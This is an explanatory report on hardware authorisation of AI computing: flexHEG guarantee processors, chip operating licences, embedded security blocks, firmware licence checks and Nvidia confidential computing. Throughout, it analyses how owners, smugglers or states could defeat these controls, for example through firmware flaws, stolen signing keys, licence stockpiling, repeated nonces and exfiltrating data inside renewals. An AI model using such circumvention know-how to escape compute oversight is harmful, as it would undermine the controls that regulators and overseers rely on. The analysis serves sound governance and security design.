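# Hardware-Enforced Authorisation of AI Computing: FlexHEG Chips and Confidential Computing

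## What hardware authorisation means and the machines it would govern

Hardware authorisation is a proposed way to control large-scale AI computing through the chips that carry it out. Developers train and run advanced AI models on AI accelerators, which are chips, such as data-centre GPUs, built for the arithmetic those models need. The largest jobs use thousands of accelerators at once. Under the proposal, each accelerator would have a mechanism that keeps it from working until an outside authority (the "authoriser") has approved the job. The authoriser could be the chip's manufacturer, a regulator or a group of states. The complete system exists only as a design so far, though several of its parts are already sold as ordinary products.

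Suppose a company wants to train a model on 10,000 accelerators in its own data centre. On ordinary machines, an engineer starts the run by typing a command. With hardware authorisation, the engineer must first send the authoriser a description of the job and of the cluster, the set of networked accelerators that will run it. The authoriser reviews the description and returns a short, digitally signed file. A small processor beside each accelerator blocks data until it has checked that the signature is genuine and that the file names this cluster and this job, so the engineer cannot start the run without authorisation.

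*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could, among other uses, block certain training runs unless one or more authorities had signed the specific run. A looser arrangement would approve the chip rather than each job, through an operating licence, a signed and time-limited permission without which the chip stops working. The paper calls the hardware a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It consists of a guarantee processor, which observes the accelerator, checks rules and can block its use, and a secure enclosure, which reveals physical tampering or reacts to it. The guarantee is "flexible" because authorised parties can update the rules after the chip has left the factory.

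### Verification and enforcement

Such hardware can serve two purposes, verification and enforcement. In verification, the user of a chip proves a claim to another party about what the chip has done, for example that training a model took fewer than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit used to count training computation. The user can still break a rule, but the evidence, or its absence, would reveal the breach. In enforcement, the hardware itself blocks the forbidden job.

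Location checks illustrate the difference between verification and enforcement, because both can use the same measurement. A chip exchanges messages with a server at a known place, and the delay puts an upper limit on the distance between them. For verification, the chip signs a statement that it is in a permitted country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents this as a way for owners to show that nobody has diverted their chips to restricted buyers. For enforcement, the chip switches to a restricted mode whenever it cannot confirm its location.

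Enforcement needs stronger hardware than verification because a cheating owner may have less to lose from being caught. A company that relies on verification wants others to believe its claims. If it opens a casing to alter the guarantee processor and inspectors later find the damage, those claims become worthless, so a casing that records the intrusion is enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore asks only for tamper evidence in verification, good enough that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. An owner under enforcement may only want the computation, and a broken seal matters little to such an owner once the chips run freely. The enclosure then has to permanently disable the accelerator, without an inspector present, before an intruder can bypass the rule-checking logic or extract secret keys.

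Unlike verification, enforcement also requires control over the accelerator. With confidential computing, software in a protected environment can already produce a credible record of a training run, but the owner can still load other software that keeps no record. Negative claims are harder to verify. A developer that wants to prove it never trained a model above some limit must account for the whole capacity of its data centres, since the run could have taken place in a single unrecorded hall.

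*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that first set out the flexHEG idea in public, argues for enforcement on the grounds that penalties after the fact may not suffice if an AI catastrophe would make them pointless. Enforcement has political as well as technical drawbacks. Whoever sets an enforced rule easily gains far-reaching power over other people's machines, whereas verification alone, as Petrie and colleagues point out, gives states no new coercive power.

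They describe a middle course called a binding commitment, in which an owner locks its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period, cannot undo the lock, and can prove to others that it is in place. Two rivals could each commit on condition that the other did. This is politically much milder than a rule imposed from outside, but the hardware is no simpler, because a lock that the owner cannot undo needs the same tamper response as one that a regulator sets.

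### Inside a server and a cluster

Petrie and Aarne use Nvidia's NVL72 as their example of a modern machine. It is a liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators, and each compute tray holds four accelerators, two host CPUs and four network interface controllers.

The accelerator does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and intermediate results. The host CPU, a general-purpose processor, runs the developer's program and sends the accelerator kernels, small programs that each carry out one step, such as a matrix multiplication. In many servers, the CPU and accelerator communicate over PCIe, a standard connection that storage and network devices also use.

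Accelerators exchange data with their neighbours over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed link, and in the NVL72 a set of switches connects every accelerator in the rack to every other at high speed. Traffic to other racks goes through the network interface controller (NIC) and over optical cables onto the backend network. A separate frontend network leads to storage and the internet. Operators monitor the hardware over a third network, the management network, through a small computer on the board called the baseboard management controller. Many of these components run their own firmware, the low-level code that operates a device, and they come from several manufacturers. Changing a NIC's firmware may therefore require help from a different company than changing the accelerator's.

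Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, an earlier generation than Blackwell. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with about half the NVLink bandwidth. Each accelerator in these runs multiplied matrices much as it would in any other job. The nature of the work shows mostly in the data that passes between accelerators, so Petrie and Aarne want to monitor those connections. Meta's run also had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and the company traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware faults. Any plan to seal accelerators in casings that technicians may not open has to allow for a failure rate like that.

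The connections differ greatly in speed. For the H100, Petrie and Aarne use figures of about 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) between the accelerator and its memory, 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) over NVLink, and 128 GB/s over PCIe towards the wider network. They use the term "interlock" for a guarantee processor, or a part it controls, that everything entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. An interlock at the PCIe connection would handle data at roughly one twenty-third of the memory rate, which makes it far easier to build. However, it would miss whatever the accelerators exchange over NVLink, unless the enclosure surrounded the whole NVLink group and the interlock was at its edge.

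### Signatures, encryption and secure boot

The file that releases the job in the opening example depends on several standard techniques. One is the hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a public algorithm computes from data of any size. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and if the algorithm is sound, nobody can practically construct a second file with the same hash. An approval can therefore identify a terabyte of training data, or a particular program, in a few dozen characters.

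A digital signature uses two mathematically linked keys. The signer applies a secret private key to the hash of a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the resulting signature but cannot produce new ones. The chip therefore needs only the authoriser's public key to recognise a genuine approval. Reading that key does not help an attacker forge approvals, but replacing it with the attacker's own public key would make the chip accept approvals the attacker signs. A guarantee processor also uses a private key of its own to sign claims about what its accelerator did, and anyone who extracts that key can forge those claims.

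Authenticated encryption hides data from outsiders and lets the recipient detect any alteration. Petrie and Aarne propose a common method, AES-GCM, for traffic between chips. Both ends share a secret key, and the sender attaches a short tag that no longer matches if someone changes the data on the way. Each message also needs a nonce, a number used only once. If the sender repeats a nonce under the same key, an attacker may be able to work out secret key material.

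Encrypting traffic at these speeds takes computing power of its own. Petrie and Aarne put AES-GCM at roughly 75 operations per byte and compare the total with the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations that an H100 can perform each second:

share of computing power ≈ bandwidth in bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

Encrypting NVLink traffic, at 900 × 10⁹ bytes per second, would take about 3 per cent. Encrypting everything that goes to and from memory would take about 11 per cent, and encrypting PCIe traffic about 0.5 per cent. (The printed line for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but 0.5 per cent is right for 128 GB/s.) These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated encryption circuits might reduce them. Even so, it seems practical to encrypt the links between accelerators but burdensome to encrypt memory traffic.

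None of this helps if the owner can replace the code that does the checking. To prevent this, a device with secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware at startup and will not run firmware that fails the check. Someone with physical access can sometimes interfere with the check, so secure boot protects better against remote attackers than against the machine's owner.

Old firmware poses a separate risk because a version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature. Rollback protection stops an owner from going back to the flawed version after installing the repair. The device keeps a minimum version number in secure memory and rejects any firmware below it.

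All these checks have to start from a part of the chip that no earlier check verifies. This part, the hardware root of trust, is small and holds the first keys and the first code to run, in a form that ordinary software cannot rewrite. Secure boot and attestation both begin there. Attestation is a signed statement of which device, firmware and software are running.

Much of this is in everyday use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives several examples. Mechanisms on the iPhone's chips keep unauthorised applications off the phone, Google verifies remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. An unwilling owner of AI accelerators is a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware,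 and CNAS notes that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions of these mechanisms to withstand such attackers.

### Origins of the flexHEG idea

Two American policy reports of January 2024 took export controls as their starting point. The RAND Corporation's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, looked for technical features that might justify exempting some chips from the controls, including offline licensing, which resembles the operating licence, and a "fixed set" of chips that can work only with one another. The other report, from CNAS, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence. In April 2024, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* described a minimal licence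 that a firmware update could add to existing chips.

The flexHEG idea came from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and was more ambitious than any of these. The August 2024 memo required that nobody be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently ruining the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware. The memo also raised the possibility of governing AI without central chip registries, location tracking or human inspections, because each device would check its own compliance.

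*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, followed on 23 August. It added a quorum, so rule updates would take effect only if, say, five of seven authorised parties signed them. It also ruled out "phoning home", meaning that a device would never report to anyone without its owner's permission and review. Work was under way at the time on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, which was not intended to meet the full security requirements.

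ARIA then commissioned a three-part report, published in April 2025. The first part gives an overview and the second covers the engineering. The third, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), assesses whether the devices could support an international agreement on frontier AI. By then Petrie and colleagues had moved some way from the original vision, and they explain why in an appendix to the first part.

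Dalrymple imagined a device that would apply a multilaterally agreed set of rules entirely on its own, with no software bugs and no vulnerability to physical attack. It would send nothing to any authority, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also limit future rules, so that no update could turn the device into a surveillance tool. The 2025 report keeps the openness, the updates and the principle that basic functions should not depend on communicating with an outside party. But it allows users to send at least minimal information to others, by choice or under legal compulsion, and treats automatic enforcement as one of several possible configurations.

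Most of the retreat follows from a chip's inability to detect everything a rule might need to refer to. Malicious intent is not a technical property of a computation, and many safety properties cannot yet be defined precisely enough for a processor to test for them when a user is trying to evade the test. Some information therefore has to reach an authority. No one could reasonably trust the first generation of these devices to be flawless either, so inspectors would have to visit them. The inspectors would need a registry of owners and locations, which the memo's proposal was meant to avoid.

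To limit future rules, for example by forbidding an update that adds a "backdoor", engineers would need a formal language to define that word and a bottom layer of firmware that is correct from the first day, because nobody could ever change it. Petrie and colleagues think this is most likely infeasible for early versions. Even if it became possible, they note, those who set the rules might decline to restrict their own future choices. States might also see a binding international ruleset as a violation of their sovereignty. Petrie and colleagues conclude that a device set up for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and without forced updates, would come closest to the spirit of the original.

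That reasoning seems sound, and it also lowers the demands on the hardware. If inspectors visit anyway, a tamper-evident casing can provide much of the protection that self-destruction would provide in the memo's design, at least against owners who want to hide what they do.

Dalrymple (2025) kept to the stricter version in *flexHEG*, a talk of 8 February 2025, which again defined the device by a list of requirements. The owner should be able to trust that no later update will make the device serve covert surveillance, and the governing authority should be able to trust that it will block forbidden computations whatever the owner tries. Dalrymple wanted rule updates to reach devices perhaps every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an emergency, whereas the April report's example is every three months. He still wanted updates to be able to restrict future policies irreversibly,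 a feature that the April report leaves out of early versions.

### Who would try to defeat it

How strong the hardware has to be depends on the opponent. CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. A covert adversary cheats only if it can stay undetected, while an open adversary is willing to be detected. Petrie and Aarne consider scenarios ranging from domestic regulation to treaty enforcement.

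A thief wants data, above all a model's weights, and may need to compromise only one device to get it. The thief may well be a rogue employee of the company that owns the weights. A smuggler wants working chips in a country where export rules forbid them, and must defeat the mechanism on each chip that will run there. CNAS wrote in January 2024 that AI chip smuggling was already happening and could grow significantly.

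A company under domestic regulation is a covert adversary. Petrie and Aarne expect it to limit knowledge of any violation to a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers, and to prefer methods that it could pass off as accidents or honest mistakes, such as leaving a firmware flaw undisclosed, reading a vague rule generously, or altering a few chips and reporting them as lost. They cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. That case suggests that more employees can keep a corporate secret than Petrie and Aarne assume.

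States that secretly break a treaty are also covert adversaries, but with far greater resources, perhaps including hundreds of specialists. Such a state may have helped to design or manufacture the hardware, since no treaty partner would readily trust a device that its rivals had built alone. It could then plant a weakness that only its own engineers know how to use. It could also sabotage a rival's accelerators through a hidden function that shuts them down on a signal or introduces small errors into their work, much as the Stuxnet software did to its target. Random inspections, tamper-evident packaging and other countries' intelligence services limit what a covert state can do, because discovery would defeat its purpose.

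Those limits would not apply to a state that breaks its commitments openly. It could assign thousands of experts to removing the mechanism and organise the work as an industrial process. A flaw in the rule-checking software would be the most useful discovery, because one exploit might work on every accelerator in the country. A physical method takes time and equipment for each chip and may destroy some of them, so it may be too expensive for a state that needs hundreds of thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for a system that costs more to circumvent than the result is worth to most actors in most circumstances. They think nation-state attackers can probably break the best enclosures available today, but they do not know what it would cost per device. No enclosure can stop a state with its own chip factories from going back to making accelerators without the mechanism, though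 this would be slower.

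## Operating licences that a chip needs in order to run

An operating licence approves a chip without examining the work the chip will do, which makes it the simplest form of hardware authorisation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, under which customers already pay for licences that unlock certain functions of a chip. An AI accelerator would need its licence to do any useful work, and some owners would have no lawful way to get one.

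### The licence cycle

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how a chip receives and uses these licences. A newly started chip has a usage allowance of zero and can do no work. A circuit on the chip generates a nonce, which the owner passes to the authoriser over the internet or on a storage device. If the authoriser wants to let the owner continue, it signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce. The circuit checks the signature against the authoriser's public key, confirms that the licence matches the nonce, and adds a fixed amount to the allowance. Each operation then lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip it controls until another licence arrives.

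The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice, because each request carries a different number. Cutting the power resets the allowance to zero, so a technician who restarts a server for repairs needs new licences for its accelerators, even if they had allowance left.

Designers can choose what the allowance counts. Clock cycles measure little more than running time, but every chip can count them, and they are enough if the authoriser only wants to turn chips on or off. Counting memory transfers or traffic between accelerators would measure AI training more closely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests counting several quantities at once, because tampering with one meter would make its readings disagree with the others. Designers can also choose what happens when the allowance runs out, from a complete halt to a slowdown of a single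 function such as memory transfer. The hardware must be able to count whichever unit is chosen. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing deployed AI agents, makes this a condition of any licensed budget and rules out vaguer units such as "abstract compute".

### Why permission has to expire

A chip that no signal can reach receives no new licences, so it stops once its allowance runs out. The licence works like the dead man's switch on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver stops pressing it. Petrie rejects the alternative of letting chips run by default and sending an "off" signal to those the authoriser wants to stop, because the signal may never arrive. A smuggler can keep a chip in an unknown building, disconnected from the internet and shielded from radio signals.

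An authority could stop a very large number of chips by refusing to renew their licences. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "pause button" for this reason, and proposes letting chips request renewals digitally or through human intermediaries. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include firmware-based licensing, and seven include on-site inspectors.

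The pause is delayed because each chip can still use up its remaining allowance. An allowance counted in operations limits how much work the chip can still do but sets no deadline for doing it. An owner who expects a refusal could leave the chip powered but idle and save the remaining operations for the most important job. To make permission end on a fixed date, the chip would need a clock that its owner could not stop or set back.

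### A firmware licence for chips already sold

Petrie's earlier design, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, puts the licence check into firmware so that manufacturers need not wait for new chips. It normally uses no nonce. The authoriser signs a small file in advance, containing one chip's identity number, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles per second would use in six to eight days. The chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than that of any licence it has already used. An owner can load several licences at once to avoid interruptions.

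The design needs three hardware features: secure boot, rollback protection and secure non-volatile memory. Secure boot and rollback protection keep the owner from installing firmware that lacks the licence check. The secure memory stores the chip's identity number and the record of used licences. It keeps its contents without power, and the owner cannot rewrite it.

Petrie cites a March 2024 product brief as evidence that Nvidia's H100 has all three. According to the brief, a component called the CEC authenticates the accelerator's firmware before it starts and provides rollback protection. Rollback protection depends on secure memory, so Petrie infers that the H100 has that too. The inference is reasonable, but the brief does not show how much of that memory is free.

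Free space matters because the safest way to record used licences is with eFuses, tiny elements that the chip can change only once. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would allow one licence every 18 days over five years, and 20 bits would allow one every three months. Chips without suitable memory could instead send the authoriser a request containing a random number at each start, as in the nonce cycle, but this would make the system more complicated.

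Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and, in the best case, deployment on new and existing chips within a year. He compares this to the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which were probably harder to write because they had to recognise a type of work. The estimate covers engineering and largely leaves out whether owners would cooperate. Someone who already holds smuggled chips has no reason to install the update. For lawful owners, Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier access to future chips.

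The design's single point of failure is the check that the chip runs only genuine, up-to-date firmware. Anyone who gets past this check can remove the licence requirement. A flaw in one signed release could stay exploitable indefinitely on every chip whose minimum version number still allows that release. A dishonest employee, or a thief with the manufacturer's signing key, could make altered firmware look legitimate. Physical attacks need to defeat only one mechanism on each chip, although Petrie expects them to require expensive equipment and to be unreliable across thousands of chips.

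An owner could also stockpile licences signed in advance and use them after the authoriser stops issuing more. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the authoriser sign new licences only after receiving attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

### What manufacturers have done since

No maker of AI accelerators appears to have adopted the firmware licence in the two and a half years since Petrie proposed it. Nvidia, whose chips the proposal mainly concerned, has publicly rejected the idea of disabling them. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, called such controls a gift to hackers and hostile actors. It compared them to the Clipper chip of 1993, a US government encryption chip with built-in access for officials, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

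Part of this objection need not apply to a licence. Nvidia was attacking controls that work remotely and without the user's knowledge or consent, whereas a manufacturer could announce a licence openly and publish the design for inspection. Nvidia's complaint about single points of failure is harder to dismiss. If the authoriser's service breaks down for long enough, lawful customers' chips stop too, even though nobody decided to stop them. Petrie also lists the destruction of the signing keys as a threat, because it would disable the chips permanently. To guard against this, he proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places.

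On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which already covers more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators. The tool assesses chips' location from server telemetry and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) noted that Nvidia had not made clear when the requirement begins, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. The announcement does not require chips to have a licence in order to run. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in early December, would also make chipmakers track advanced processors and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional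 push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The press also uses "kill switch" for products that do not license chips. Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, describes one such product, Sentry, an Nvidia system that quarantines AI agents when they cross a security boundary. Sharma (2026), in *'Kill switch'*, knew of no widely documented case in which a company had admitted to remotely disabling chips already in customers' hands over an export-control violation.

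### Thousands of locks in one chip

Petrie's second design, from September 2025, addresses the single point of failure by putting thousands of copies of the lock in the accelerator. Each copy, which he calls a security block, generates its own nonce, checks its own licences and keeps its own allowance. It also performs a small but necessary part of the chip's normal work. For example, it might contain a switch that sends data left or right depending on the first bit of an address. When the block's allowance reaches zero, the switch stops working, and any computation that relies on it fails.

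Operating licences are mainly meant to stop a well-funded private group, such as a secret project with a billion dollars to spend, from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. A more ambitious aim is to withstand a state that attacks the chips openly. The designer would place the licence circuitry right beside the circuitry it controls, so that an attacker who tries to remove one may damage the other.

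Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), for which engineers have built circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes about 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the complete block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

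Petrie treats this as a share of the chip's area as well. The two shares are equal only if the blocks are packed as tightly as the rest of the chip, and the estimate leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences. Even at several times the estimate, the area would be small. He expects more trouble from the layout, because engineers must fit thousands of blocks among circuits with strict timing limits. A faulty block could also stop a lawful owner's work.

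### The chance of a repeated nonce

A random nonce protects against reuse only if the same number practically never comes up twice. Petrie's nonces have 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. He estimates how many old licences an attacker might have collected, but the footnote contains a slip. Its factors are 1,000 blocks per chip, a million chips, two licences per block per day and five years of 365 days:

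10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹²

That is 3.65 trillion licences, but the footnote gives about 36 trillion, which fits the 10,000 blocks per chip that he uses to calculate the area. The chance that a new nonce matches one from an old licence is about 1 in 10²⁶ with 3.65 trillion old licences, and about 1 in 10²⁵, the printed figure, with 36.5 trillion.

The error makes no practical difference. Suppose an attacker had a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, and every block could produce a new nonce each second. Even against the larger collection, the first match would take about 30 million years on average, and it would unlock one block for the length of one licence. The calculation assumes that the nonces are truly random. A faulty or sabotaged generator that produced only a few billion different values would soon repeat them. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness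 in each block, but it is hard to verify that a random number generator is sound.

### Blocks that rest on different assumptions

For that reason, Petrie would mix several kinds of block in the same chip. One kind uses no random numbers and instead forms each nonce from the block's identity number and a counter. The counter advances by permanently writing one bit of antifuse memory (similar in use to an eFuse) for each licence, so daily licences over five years need about 2,000 bits. This design protects against a bad random number generator, but writing the bits takes a high voltage from outside the block. Petrie notes that an attacker may be able to disable that supply, in which case the counter would stop advancing and old licences could be reused.

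Another kind replaces public-key cryptography with secret keys that the block and the authoriser share, using the AES-256 cipher. It guards against a quantum computer or an unexpected mathematical advance breaking the signature method. However, the chip then contains a secret worth stealing, which the main design avoids. Each block should therefore have its own key, so that extracting one key does not unlock the other blocks. Petrie's estimate that an AES circuit made with 40-nanometre technology takes up 20 square micrometres needs checking, because a single simple gate at that scale takes up roughly one square micrometre and an AES circuit needs thousands of gates.

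The last kind uses no cryptography at all, in case the algorithms or the circuits that carry them out turn out to be flawed. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits. Each nonce picks out 50 of them, and a valid licence must state those 50 correctly. About 100 monthly licences over five years, allowing for some restarts, would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An eavesdropper who had recorded every licence would then know about half of any new answer and have to guess the other 25 bits:

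2²⁵ = 33.5 million guesses

With a one-second delay per guess, trying them all would take a little over a year. An eavesdropper could succeed considerably sooner, because some nonces will happen to require many bits that the eavesdropper already knows. The block is a useful obstacle if the cryptography fails, but it would be weak protection by itself.

### What anyone has built

No one appears to have fabricated an accelerator with embedded security blocks. The paper contains a design and an analysis of possible attacks, but no circuit simulation or trial layout. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-chip metering, including Petrie's blocks, as still needing research and development. Until someone manufactures a test chip and hands it to attackers, nobody can know how many blocks a skilled laboratory could disable before the chip stopped being useful.

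The nearest working device is much smaller. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate placed between a processor and a small accelerator. The gate is built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. A separate board acts as the authority and encrypts each approved job together with a sequence number. The gate holds back the complete job while checking it, then marks the approval as used before starting the accelerator.

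In tests with a language model, El-Hadedy's gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that were altered or repeats of earlier ones. Checking a job delayed its start by about ten microseconds. El-Hadedy also proved that the release logic behaves correctly for all inputs. The results show that simple hardware can enforce single-use approvals on an unmodified accelerator with little delay.

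They do not show that such hardware would withstand a hostile owner. El-Hadedy excludes physical attacks and assumes trusted control of the key, the reset and the FPGA's configuration. The reset assumption is a large one, because a reset erases the gate's key and its record of past jobs. Petrie's main block would avoid this weakness by issuing a new random nonce after every restart. The device also has only one gate, so it offers no evidence about how much protection thousands of copies would give.

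### How long a licence should last

A shorter licence lets the authoriser's refusal take effect sooner, but it must be renewed more often, which makes more work for everyone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* leaves open how long a licence should last. Petrie assumes two licences a day when he estimates the nonce risk, one a day for blocks with counters, and one a month for blocks without cryptography. He recommends licences that last for days, to allow for communication failures.

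The table compares the effects of different licence lengths for a million chips in constant use, each with 10,000 blocks and a separate signature for every block.

| Length of licence at full use | Licences per block over five years | Signatures per second for all chips |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12 hours | 3,650 | 231,000 |
| 1 day | 1,825 | 116,000 |
| 1 week | 261 | 16,500 |
| 30 days | 61 | 3,900 |

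The middle column also gives the number of permanent bits a counter would need. Weekly licences might fit into the spare memory of an existing chip if it has hundreds of free bits, but daily ones almost certainly would not. The last column shows how having so many locks increases the number of signatures needed. The firmware design needs one signature per chip, so a million chips on 12-hour licences would require only about 23 signatures per second. With embedded blocks, the authoriser would have to run a large automated signing service, and keys in constant use are harder to protect than keys in a vault. One signature could perhaps cover all the nonces from a chip, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check that its own nonce was included.

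Renewal also sends data out of the data centre. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per chip, which is again consistent with roughly 1,000 blocks. Ten thousand nonces of 16 bytes each would come to 160 kilobytes per chip, or 1.6 gigabytes for a cluster of 10,000 chips. That volume is easy to handle, but a security officer cannot tell a random number from an encrypted secret by looking at it. Each renewal could therefore be used to smuggle confidential data out of a data centre that is deliberately cut off from the internet.

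Lawful owners would probably push for long licences, because the accelerators in a large training run depend on one another's results and a missed renewal on one server could hold up thousands of chips. Licences of about a week seem a tolerable compromise for export controls, since a smuggler gains little from a few more days of use. They are poorly suited to an emergency, since a developer could do a lot of training in a week.

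### The comparison with digital rights management

Rohlf (2024), writing about the earlier RAND and CNAS proposals, compared hardware licensing to digital rights management (DRM), which publishers use to restrict how films, games and music are used after they are sold. In both cases, the person who wants to defeat the lock has it and can study it for as long as they like. Rohlf accepts that the secure part of the iPhone has largely withstood attack, but expects anyone evading export controls to spend far more than people spend on unlocking phones.

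The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a pirate who defeats the protection on a film can copy it for everyone, whereas a smuggler with 10,000 chips cannot copy computing power and has to unlock every chip. This helps only if each additional chip adds to the attacker's costs, so Rohlf asks for a design in which the cost of an attack rises at least in proportion to the number of chips. The firmware licence may not meet this requirement, because an attacker could use one software flaw to unlock every chip that shares it.

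Petrie proposes protecting each chip with thousands of embedded blocks that act as independent locks. A defender normally has to stop every attack, while an attacker needs only one to succeed, and Petrie argues that the blocks reverse this situation. An attacker who altered the circuits one by one would need up to 100 million precise edits to unlock 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each. The features on the most advanced chips are also too small for most common editing tools to resolve. Attacks that use voltage changes or lasers to disturb a check are usually unreliable even against one circuit, and here they would have to succeed against thousands.

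Having 10,000 blocks is a strong defence against physical attacks that deal with blocks individually. It is much weaker against shared flaws, because a design mistake would be present in every block. Someone who stole the authoriser's key could also issue valid licences to all of them, and a program might be able to use a route through the chip that no block controls. Petrie's countermeasures include audits of the finished layout, several different block designs and separate keys for separate batches of chips. These would reduce the risks but, like DRM, they depend on careful work by a few designers and auditors.

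An attacker may not have to defeat every block. Petrie refers to "every single security block" in his introduction but to a majority later on. Manufacturers already design accelerators to work with some defective units switched off, so a partly unlocked chip might still be useful. The number of blocks an attacker must defeat would depend on where the designers put them, especially on whether they guard routes that all the data must take.

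Rohlf also argues that if some chips of similar performance lack the mechanism, an adversary will use those instead, however secure the mechanism is. A firmware update could reach accelerators whose owners cooperate, but nobody can add security blocks to a finished chip. Every accelerator sold before the blocks were introduced would keep running without a licence until it wore out or became too slow to be useful.

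## Confidential computing on AI accelerators

Nvidia's recent data-centre accelerators can already prove to a remote party which firmware they are running. Nvidia sells this feature as part of confidential computing, which runs programs in hardware-isolated, encrypted environments. Unlike an operating licence, this feature cannot stop an owner from using a chip, but it lets someone else withhold a model or dataset until the machine has proved how it is configured.

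A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Nvidia built its version for customers who rent computers they do not control, such as a developer that puts its model on a cloud company's server and wants to keep the weights from that company's administrators and other tenants. Hardware authorisation has to constrain the cluster's owner, who may also be the customer who chooses the software. A TEE that keeps the operator out does not help an authoriser who has no say over what runs inside it.

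### One job from start-up to first calculation

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed what happens when a developer runs its model on a cloud company's H100. They intercepted messages between Nvidia's software and an H100, then compared them with Nvidia's patents and published code.

Nvidia's system relies on the server's CPU, which first creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, using either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the cloud company's software never holds. The hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can normally read their memory, but here it can read only encrypted data. The CPU also records a hash of the software it loads at launch.

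The accelerator boots its own firmware through a chain of small internal processors. A boot program fixed in the chip checks the first processor's firmware, and on some boards a separate security controller checks it too. The first processor then verifies Nvidia's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the chip. Another processor, SEC2, handles many security functions. Gu and colleagues could not observe how SEC2 starts, because this happens entirely inside the chip.

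Next, the driver in the virtual machine and the GPU System Processor set up an encrypted session. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets devices identify themselves and agree on keys. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from one shared secret. Thirty-two protect the engines that copy data in bulk, and the two processors have six each. Every bulk-copy channel keeps a counter that advances with each message, so an attacker who records an encrypted message cannot reuse it.

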